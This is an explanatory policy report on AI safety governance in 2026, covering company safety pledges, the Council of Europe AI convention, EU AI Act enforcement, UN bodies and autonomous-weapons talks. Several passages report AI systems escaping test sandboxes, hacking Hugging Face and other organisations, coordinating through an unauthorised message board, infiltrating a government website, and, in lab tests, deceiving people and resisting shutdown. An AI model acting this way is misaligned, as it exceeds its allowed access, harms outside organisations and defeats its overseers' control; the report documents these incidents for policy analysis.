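As Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build their own controls. That is a fair point about deployment safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. The two assessments use different methods and reviewers, but both put Anthropic first with a mediocre mark.

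Paragraph VI, on roles and resources, is the hardest for outsiders to check. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a breach is against Google. On 25 March 2025, the company released its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without a model card, a document reporting how the developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

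In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK later counted 63 signatures. The signatories called the release a "troubling breach of trust" and cited paragraph VIII, because Google had refused to tell journalists whether the British government's AI institute had tested the model. They also objected to Google calling the model "experimental", since anyone on the internet could use it.

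*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google's reply that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The reply came five months after the release and supplied part of what paragraph VIII requires.

Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was not clearly a breach, because neither Paragraph VIII nor the promise to report on a model's capabilities sets a deadline. But the delay defeated the purpose of reporting, since people who might have wanted to know about the model's risks were already using it. The delay is harder to defend under an older promise. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports for all major releases that were more powerful than existing models, and Fortune (2025) concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

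Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models were better. The Seoul definition gives this argument some support, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

The parliamentarians asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. Adding these terms to the commitments themselves would be useful, because outsiders would have something specific to check.

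### What happened to the promise to pause

Companies have revised their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revisions are minor. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, and its reason is plausible, but a rule does not constrain a company much if the company can rewrite it after missing it.

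The February 2026 revision was far more important. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

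Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a good case that their own models are safe, and to wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage and commercial pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy.

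Anthropic's main argument is that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argued, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company alone might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards. According to a RAND report it cited, protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

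This argument has some merit, because a pause by one developer does not remove the danger from the others. But every competing company can make the same argument. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Stelling and colleagues warned that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure their own risk against their competitors'. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause.

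Critics of Anthropic were angrier about trust than about the company's reasoning. One contributor to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that some observers now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

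Anthropic's new policy of delaying only under certain competitive conditions is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. In paragraph IV, companies commit not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, and this commitment does not depend on what other companies do. The preamble does allow approaches to evolve, and Anthropic published its reasons for the change, as the preamble requires. Its best defence is probably that companies set their own thresholds and may move them, but that would also mean paragraph IV never bound any company very tightly.

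Companies sometimes stop without a firm pledge to do so. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the first results from Astra, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. This goes further than paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, which calls for checks during training only "as appropriate".

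By December, OpenAI was calling for thresholds that all developers would share, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not say where to set them. So both companies now believe that promises made separately, as the Seoul commitments were, will not hold under competition.

### Do voluntary promises lead to law or delay it?

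Defenders of voluntary commitments say they can lead to legislation. Companies try out a practice, legislators see that it is feasible, and the law then requires it of everyone. Anthropic says that policies like its own helped to inform laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, all of which call for safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its existing practices fit the Californian and European rules. Legislators would have found it harder to require safety frameworks if no company had written one.

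The opposing argument is that voluntary promises give governments an excuse to delay binding rules. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The American Bazaar reported that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, has accused American AI companies of lobbying against binding safety standards while being less regulated than restaurants. If he is right, some companies treat voluntary promises as a substitute for law.

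Neither side can show what governments would have done without the commitments. The evidence fits a modest version of the first argument, that the promises influenced what some laws contain. There is less evidence that they made legislation come sooner. Anthropic had hoped that reaching its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but admits that this mostly did not happen. Laws have also influenced the companies. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies, including xAI and Meta, published new or fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

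Making companies' promises legally enforceable can encourage them to write vaguer ones. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that chooses the wording of its framework has good reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". Legislators can limit this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's code of practice does for the companies that sign it.

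## Which agreements are legally binding?

The first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, was not in force on 6 December 2026. The binding rules that frontier developers already face across borders come mainly from the EU's AI Act, a regional law that foreign companies must follow to sell in the EU.

### How governments negotiated the convention

In 2019, the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes two of the options in the committee's December 2020 report. An ordinary convention would impose concrete duties and give rights to people and companies, while a framework convention would let each government decide how to carry out its principles. The committee saw three advantages in a framework convention. It would avoid detailed duties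 that might be premature, more states would agree to be bound by it, and it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

A second committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 of its member states took part, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, several other countries, and 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry. But the governments dealt with the most contentious points in confidential sessions, and outsiders know little about who asked for what. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the negotiators had weakened the protections, notably by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly.

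The convention was adopted in May 2024 and opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. China took no part in the drafting, so under the adopted text the Council can invite it to join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees.

### What it requires of governments

The convention is meant to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that protect privacy, equality and human dignity, make AI systems suitably transparent, and ensure that someone is accountable for harm. It must also seek to protect the independence of its courts and people's fair access to public debate. A government whose laws already do these things may have little to change.

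The provisions on remedies are more concrete. If a public agency uses an AI system to decide who receives disability benefits, the government has to ensure that the agency documents the system, that rejected applicants can get enough information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. These duties apply only where a government's other international obligations already require a remedy. They could still help, because in many countries people refused a benefit by an algorithm have no practical way to find out why.

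Governments must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessment continues throughout a system's life and includes, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium, but may conclude that none do.

### Companies, security and research

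The convention treats five kinds of activity differently.

| Activity | What a party has to do |
|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
| AI used by other private companies | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's main duties or by "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | Nothing under the convention, on the understanding that the activity respects international law and democratic institutions |
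| National defence | Nothing; the convention does not cover it |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The choice about private companies matters most for frontier AI. A party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention, and may change it at any time. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed three such declarations. The EU and Norway chose to apply the main duties to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. Parties that choose other measures must still address risks in line with the convention's purpose (European Commission, 2025), but the convention sets no minimum standard for those measures, so this duty is hard to breach.

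The national security exclusion is also wide. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the convention's explanatory report, it applies to activities by any type of entity. A government could therefore exempt a private developer's work for its intelligence agencies from the convention.

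### Who checks, and when it enters into force

Each party must assign one or more independent national bodies to oversee compliance. A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the EU and the states that have joined, handles international follow-up. Each party reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and propose amendments. It cannot impose fines or send inspectors, so the international check consists of governments reading one another's reports. A party can also leave with three to four months' notice.

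The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The latest signatory, Albania, signed in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four others had ratified on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

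The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three that must come from member states. No EU country has signed in its own name, so unless more states sign, the three will have to come from the 15 other European signatories, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Three is a small number to require, and the delay of more than two years suggests that few governments see the convention as urgent.

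### What would it change for a frontier developer?

The convention would change very little for a company like OpenAI or Google DeepMind if it entered into force now. It has no rule specific to general-purpose models, no compute threshold, and no duty to keep a dangerous model off the market. In the EU, the AI Act already applies the convention to companies. The United States has signed, but if it ratified, it could choose "other appropriate measures" and argue that its existing laws were enough.

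There could be some indirect effects. Public agencies that have to document their AI systems would probably ask developers for more information. Governments would also have to exchange, "as appropriate", useful information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research. This duty applies despite the exclusion for research, so it could cover a failure in an unreleased model.

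The main criticism is that the treaty is weakest on private companies, which do most AI development. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has always held that a binding instrument should cover them. It nevertheless "warmly" welcomed the final draft. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the assembly proposed limits on the national security exclusion and urged member states to apply the convention fully to private companies when they ratified it. The negotiators still let each state choose whether to do so.

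They argued that a stricter text would have had fewer parties. The assembly itself accepted that the provisions were general and abstract because of diverse legal and political traditions. Stoyanova adds that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because governments must read them together with existing human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and could use this one too. If it did, its judgments against particular governments could give force to a vague principle about transparency.

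This answer works well for the benefits claimant but poorly for frontier safety, because courts usually rule after someone has suffered harm, and only some of the signatories, not including the United States, are under the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction. The argument about participation would also be stronger if more of the governments that secured a flexible text had ratified it.

### How the EU binds foreign developers

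A company in San Francisco that offers a model in the EU is subject to the AI Act, wherever it trained the model. It can avoid the Act by not offering the model there, but it would lose many customers.

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The AI Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, which covers the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission can also designate other models, and says a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive. A developer therefore cannot avoid these rules simply by achieving dangerous abilities with less compute.

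Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had four main duties: to test the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules; and to keep the models secure. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these duties bind companies whether or not they agreed to them.

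A code of practice explains in more detail how companies can meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had also signed by August 2025, while xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, companies reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The chapter's content resembles the Seoul commitments, but here a regulator can ask whether a company has done what it said.

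The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, run its own evaluations, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must provide access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can answer preliminary findings before a fine (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

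The AI Office is small for this job. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

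### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers followed accidents during model evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

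The Commission had asked both companies for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, neither company was under formal investigation, and nobody had found that either had broken the law.

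### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for "research, testing and development" of systems and models that are not yet on the market or in service (MLex, 2026). On a plain reading, that describes what both companies were doing when their models escaped.

The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reading makes practical sense because a model can escape before release, so a duty to prevent loss of control is of limited use if it begins only then.

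But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then; recalling a product, for example, makes little sense if nobody has sold it.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that this term means temporary testing outside the laboratory with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, so the limit does not apply to a model that breaks out of a sandbox, even if it reaches a real service such as Hugging Face. The Council of Europe's convention, which is not in force, has a more useful limit for such cases because its research exclusion ends when testing could interfere with human rights, whether or not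 anyone planned the interference.

The Commission's case is probably strongest for models that the companies were preparing to sell or had already sold in some version, and it is weakest for models that a company intends to use only in its own research. The Commission may also have a narrower case over incident reporting. Soares says OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an accident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. A missing report is easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, although OpenAI could still argue that the exemption covered the test.

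A fine would also not be enough on its own. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can respond to a restriction by saying it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit suggested that regulators check whether companies follow the code of practice and specify the safeguards they expect, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem. If the exemption turns out to block even these measures, the EU would have to amend the Act, which some of the lawmakers and lawyers MLex interviewed are already considering.

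## What have the United Nations and other global bodies set up?

The EU can bind foreign developers because it controls access to a large market. The United Nations lacks that leverage, but nearly every government is a member. Since 2024 those governments have agreed on several AI resolutions, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, none of which obliges anyone to make frontier AI safer. China and 28 other countries have signed a treaty to found a new AI organisation, and the parties to an older arms convention have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons.

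| Body or process | Who takes part | What it does | Power to bind governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members, with one vote each | Debates and recommends | None over their AI policies |
| Scientific panel | 40 experts | Assesses the evidence on AI | None |
| Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies and others | Discusses AI governance once a year | None |
| Security Council | 15 members, five with a veto | Handles threats to peace | Yes, but it has never used this power on frontier AI |
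| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Promotes cooperation on AI | Founded by treaty, with no known safety rules |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 parties to an arms convention | Draft rules for one class of weapon | Could adopt a binding protocol, but only by consensus |

### What the General Assembly can and cannot do

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can discuss almost any subject and make recommendations. Its decisions bind members on internal matters such as the UN's budget, but the Assembly can only recommend that they regulate AI. It can also create bodies, ask the Secretary-General for reports and convene treaty negotiations.

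No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which makes it useful when a few states are blocking a treaty elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference negotiating it. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States proposed it, and in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat Kariuki later praised this as American leadership. The resolution called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI but did not cover military uses. In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal to help developing countries gain the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Neither resolution went to a vote, so each country let the other's pass. That December,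 the Netherlands and South Korea put forward a third resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI.

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on digital technology, as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. Most of the Compact concerns matters such as internet access and data, but leaders also promised to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI within the UN. The Assembly created both in August 2025, again without a vote. Governments therefore kept their promise within a year, which is better than the summit series managed with its shared risk thresholds. This promise was also much easier to keep, because it required nothing of their own AI industries.

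### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). The Secretary-General proposed the list, and the Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States, which had led the first resolution less than two years earlier, complained that the UN was overreaching.

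The members come from 37 countries and include physicians, economists, computer scientists and a philosopher. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

The panel assesses evidence and makes no recommendations. *AI explained*, from the UN information centre UNRIC, describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Journalists pressed the co-chairs on this when they presented the panel's preliminary report at a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The question was timely because the American government had restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the night before. Bengio replied that policy advice would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide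 evidence that governments would accept. Ressa said the report had to be usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

In its preliminary report, the panel found that AI progress was accelerating and that a few companies and countries were making the most important decisions about it. The United States alone has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. The panel also found that no known technical method guarantees that an AI system will follow instructions or laws. In laboratory tests, some systems have deceived people and resisted being shut down. Bengio warned that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage its risks might lead to catastrophe.

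The panel also described benefits in health, science, education and agriculture, and its co-chairs did not present disaster as inevitable. Ressa stressed that the future was not yet decided, and Bengio said that people could still choose how to develop the technology, for instance by putting honest answers ahead of profit.

Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on them. The most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. This need for broad agreement makes the report hard to dismiss as the opinion of one camp. However, serious risks on which experts disagree, including several from frontier AI, may get less space than they deserve.

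A bigger problem is that AI is advancing faster than the panel can report on it. The panel wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. These included the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, which had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74%, though with the help of tools. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and parts of it will probably be out of date when it appears.

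Shorter publications can help with this. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI agents, which described how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief appeared two months after the incident, which is quick for a UN body. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that it came out just as the Assembly opened its annual session. Ministers therefore had the account while they were in New York. Aguirre (2026) recalls in *Statement* that the panel also warned that week that current safeguards were "unravelling".

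### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said it would begin to turn science into shared action, "with every nation at the same table". When journalists asked the panel's co-chairs what policies they recommended, Ressa said that policy recommendations would be made in Geneva.

Governments, companies and researchers use the dialogue to exchange experience and discuss cooperation, but the Assembly did not give it the power to prescribe anything. Its co-chairs summarise the discussions, and the summaries feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The panel leaves recommendations to the dialogue, which leaves decisions to national governments. There is a reasonable case for separating evidence from politics, but nobody in this arrangement currently has the job of proposing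 a rule and putting it to a vote.

The dialogue's main advantage is that it is open to every UN member, so countries without frontier developers can question the governments that have them without an invitation from a summit host. This is worth less if the most important government rejects the dialogue. The United States had already voted against the panel whose report was the basis for the discussion, and in September President Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. China supports a role for the UN but also launched its own organisation in Shanghai nine days after the Geneva meeting closed. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes this pattern.

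### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member when it finds a threat to international peace, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its resolutions. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 (United Nations, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*). It discussed AI again in 2024 and in September 2025, when South Korea's president chaired a debate (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). At the end of 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and peace (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). The other eleven Council members, including four of the five with a veto, had not signed it.

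France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial briefing for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. If the Council accepted that frontier AI could threaten international peace, it would have the legal power to act.

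Bengio spoke, as did the heads of three companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Their proposals, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped most on incident reporting. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another. Amodei proposed that countries notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue went furthest on disclosure, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, which are records of everything an AI agent did.

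An incident disclosed that day illustrates the need for such a system. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The public learned of this cross-border incident about three months after it happened.

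Altman and Amodei also called for common standards for testing frontier models. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building ways for states to verify one another's commitments. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked for a stricter measure, licensing frontier AI. Developers would then need permission before going ahead. The narrow agreements are much more likely to win support, but a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would do nothing about a model that escapes from its developer.

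Delangue partly disagreed with the other speakers about the danger. He thought the biggest risk was an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery and fear, and recommended wider use of open-source AI. The experience of his company, Hugging Face, gives this some support. It defended itself against OpenAI's agents with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, although an attacker would value the lack of restrictions just as much.

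The governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He added that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia accepted that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. It also wanted international discussion to proceed by consensus and between governments, which would leave little room for the scientists and companies who had just spoken. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and that the companies that make it are transparent.

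The meeting was a briefing, and Xinhua's reports describe no vote or adopted text. A binding resolution would have been unlikely to pass, since the United States and Russia oppose international control and each has a veto. The meeting's value was mainly political. It put loss of control on the agenda of the one UN body that can bind states, and two rival developers said on the record there that they wanted common standards.

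### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China proposed a new international body for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members, and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed for China. Guterres attended the ceremony, but the organisation is independent and not a UN agency.

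As Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, the founding agreement is a treaty, which gives it more legal force than anything the AI summits produced. However, a treaty can create an organisation without regulating its subject. The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's account mentions no requirement for members to test models, report incidents or limit what their companies build. By the five tests, the organisation has members and a legal basis, but no known safety duty that anyone could breach.

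The case for it is that a permanent organisation with staff can do more for countries without frontier developers than a two-day summit can. It could train officials, share tools and help countries that cannot afford an AI safety institute. Because China takes part, it could also in principle influence frontier development, which most international bodies cannot do.

There are also good reasons for doubt. The United States is not among the signatories that Xinhua names, and it seems unlikely to join a Chinese-led body while it rejects global governance in general. China will host the organisation and is by far the strongest AI power among the known members, so the others may find it hard to criticise Chinese developers. The organisation's work also partly overlaps with the UN dialogue. The United States does not believe in the dialogue and does not belong to the organisation, so if governments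 divide their attention between the two, neither is likely to produce a rule for American companies, which build many of the most capable models. What the organisation does about safety in its first years will be a better basis for judging it than its founding text.

### Autonomous weapons: a long attempt at binding rules

Governments have already tried to write binding international rules for one use of AI, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts excessively cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Like a framework convention, it leaves the detailed rules on particular weapons to separate protocols. This approach worked in 1995, when the parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle.

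The parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. Since 2024 the group has worked on a draft text, under a mandate that left open whether it would be binding. The draft has two tiers. Under the first, states would not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Under the second, states would keep other autonomous weapons under human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, with measures such as limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack. A commander might be allowed to let a system shoot down incoming missiles around a ship for an hour, but not to send one into a town to look for fighters.

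Most governments want to go further. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution in favour of more work on the subject. Russia voted against it. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with both the United States and Russia opposed. These votes have no effect on the convention, whose parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

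The experts' mandate led up to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, where states were due to consider a possible basis for a future instrument (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). In September, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York had urged the parties to start treaty negotiations at the conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The conference ran over into Saturday morning and ended without a mandate to negotiate, because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to Russia and the United States.

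The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Governments may still be arguing about that question then, fourteen years after the first discussions. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, fairly describes the result as a minimal consensus among the convention's 128 parties. The talks and the draft have survived, but Russia or the United States can object again in 2028.

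Campaigners blame the consensus rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads the campaign Stop Killer Robots, pointed out that armies are already using autonomous technology on the battlefield, so each year of delay does harm. Defenders of consensus can reply that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, and that a ban without them would mostly restrain countries that were not going to build these weapons anyway. But taking part has not led those powers to accept anything, which makes this argument less persuasive.

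The majority that supports rules on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, or take its draft to the General Assembly, as governments did with the Arms Trade Treaty. When the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a ban the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most of the world's countries did, and the treaty made the weapon much less acceptable.

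Either route would probably work less well for frontier AI. The countries most harmed by landmines could ban them on their own territory, but a domestic ban does little against a foreign AI model. The weapons talks also had an existing convention, a detailed draft and the support of more than 150 states, none of which frontier AI has yet.

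## How do governments test models and share warnings together?

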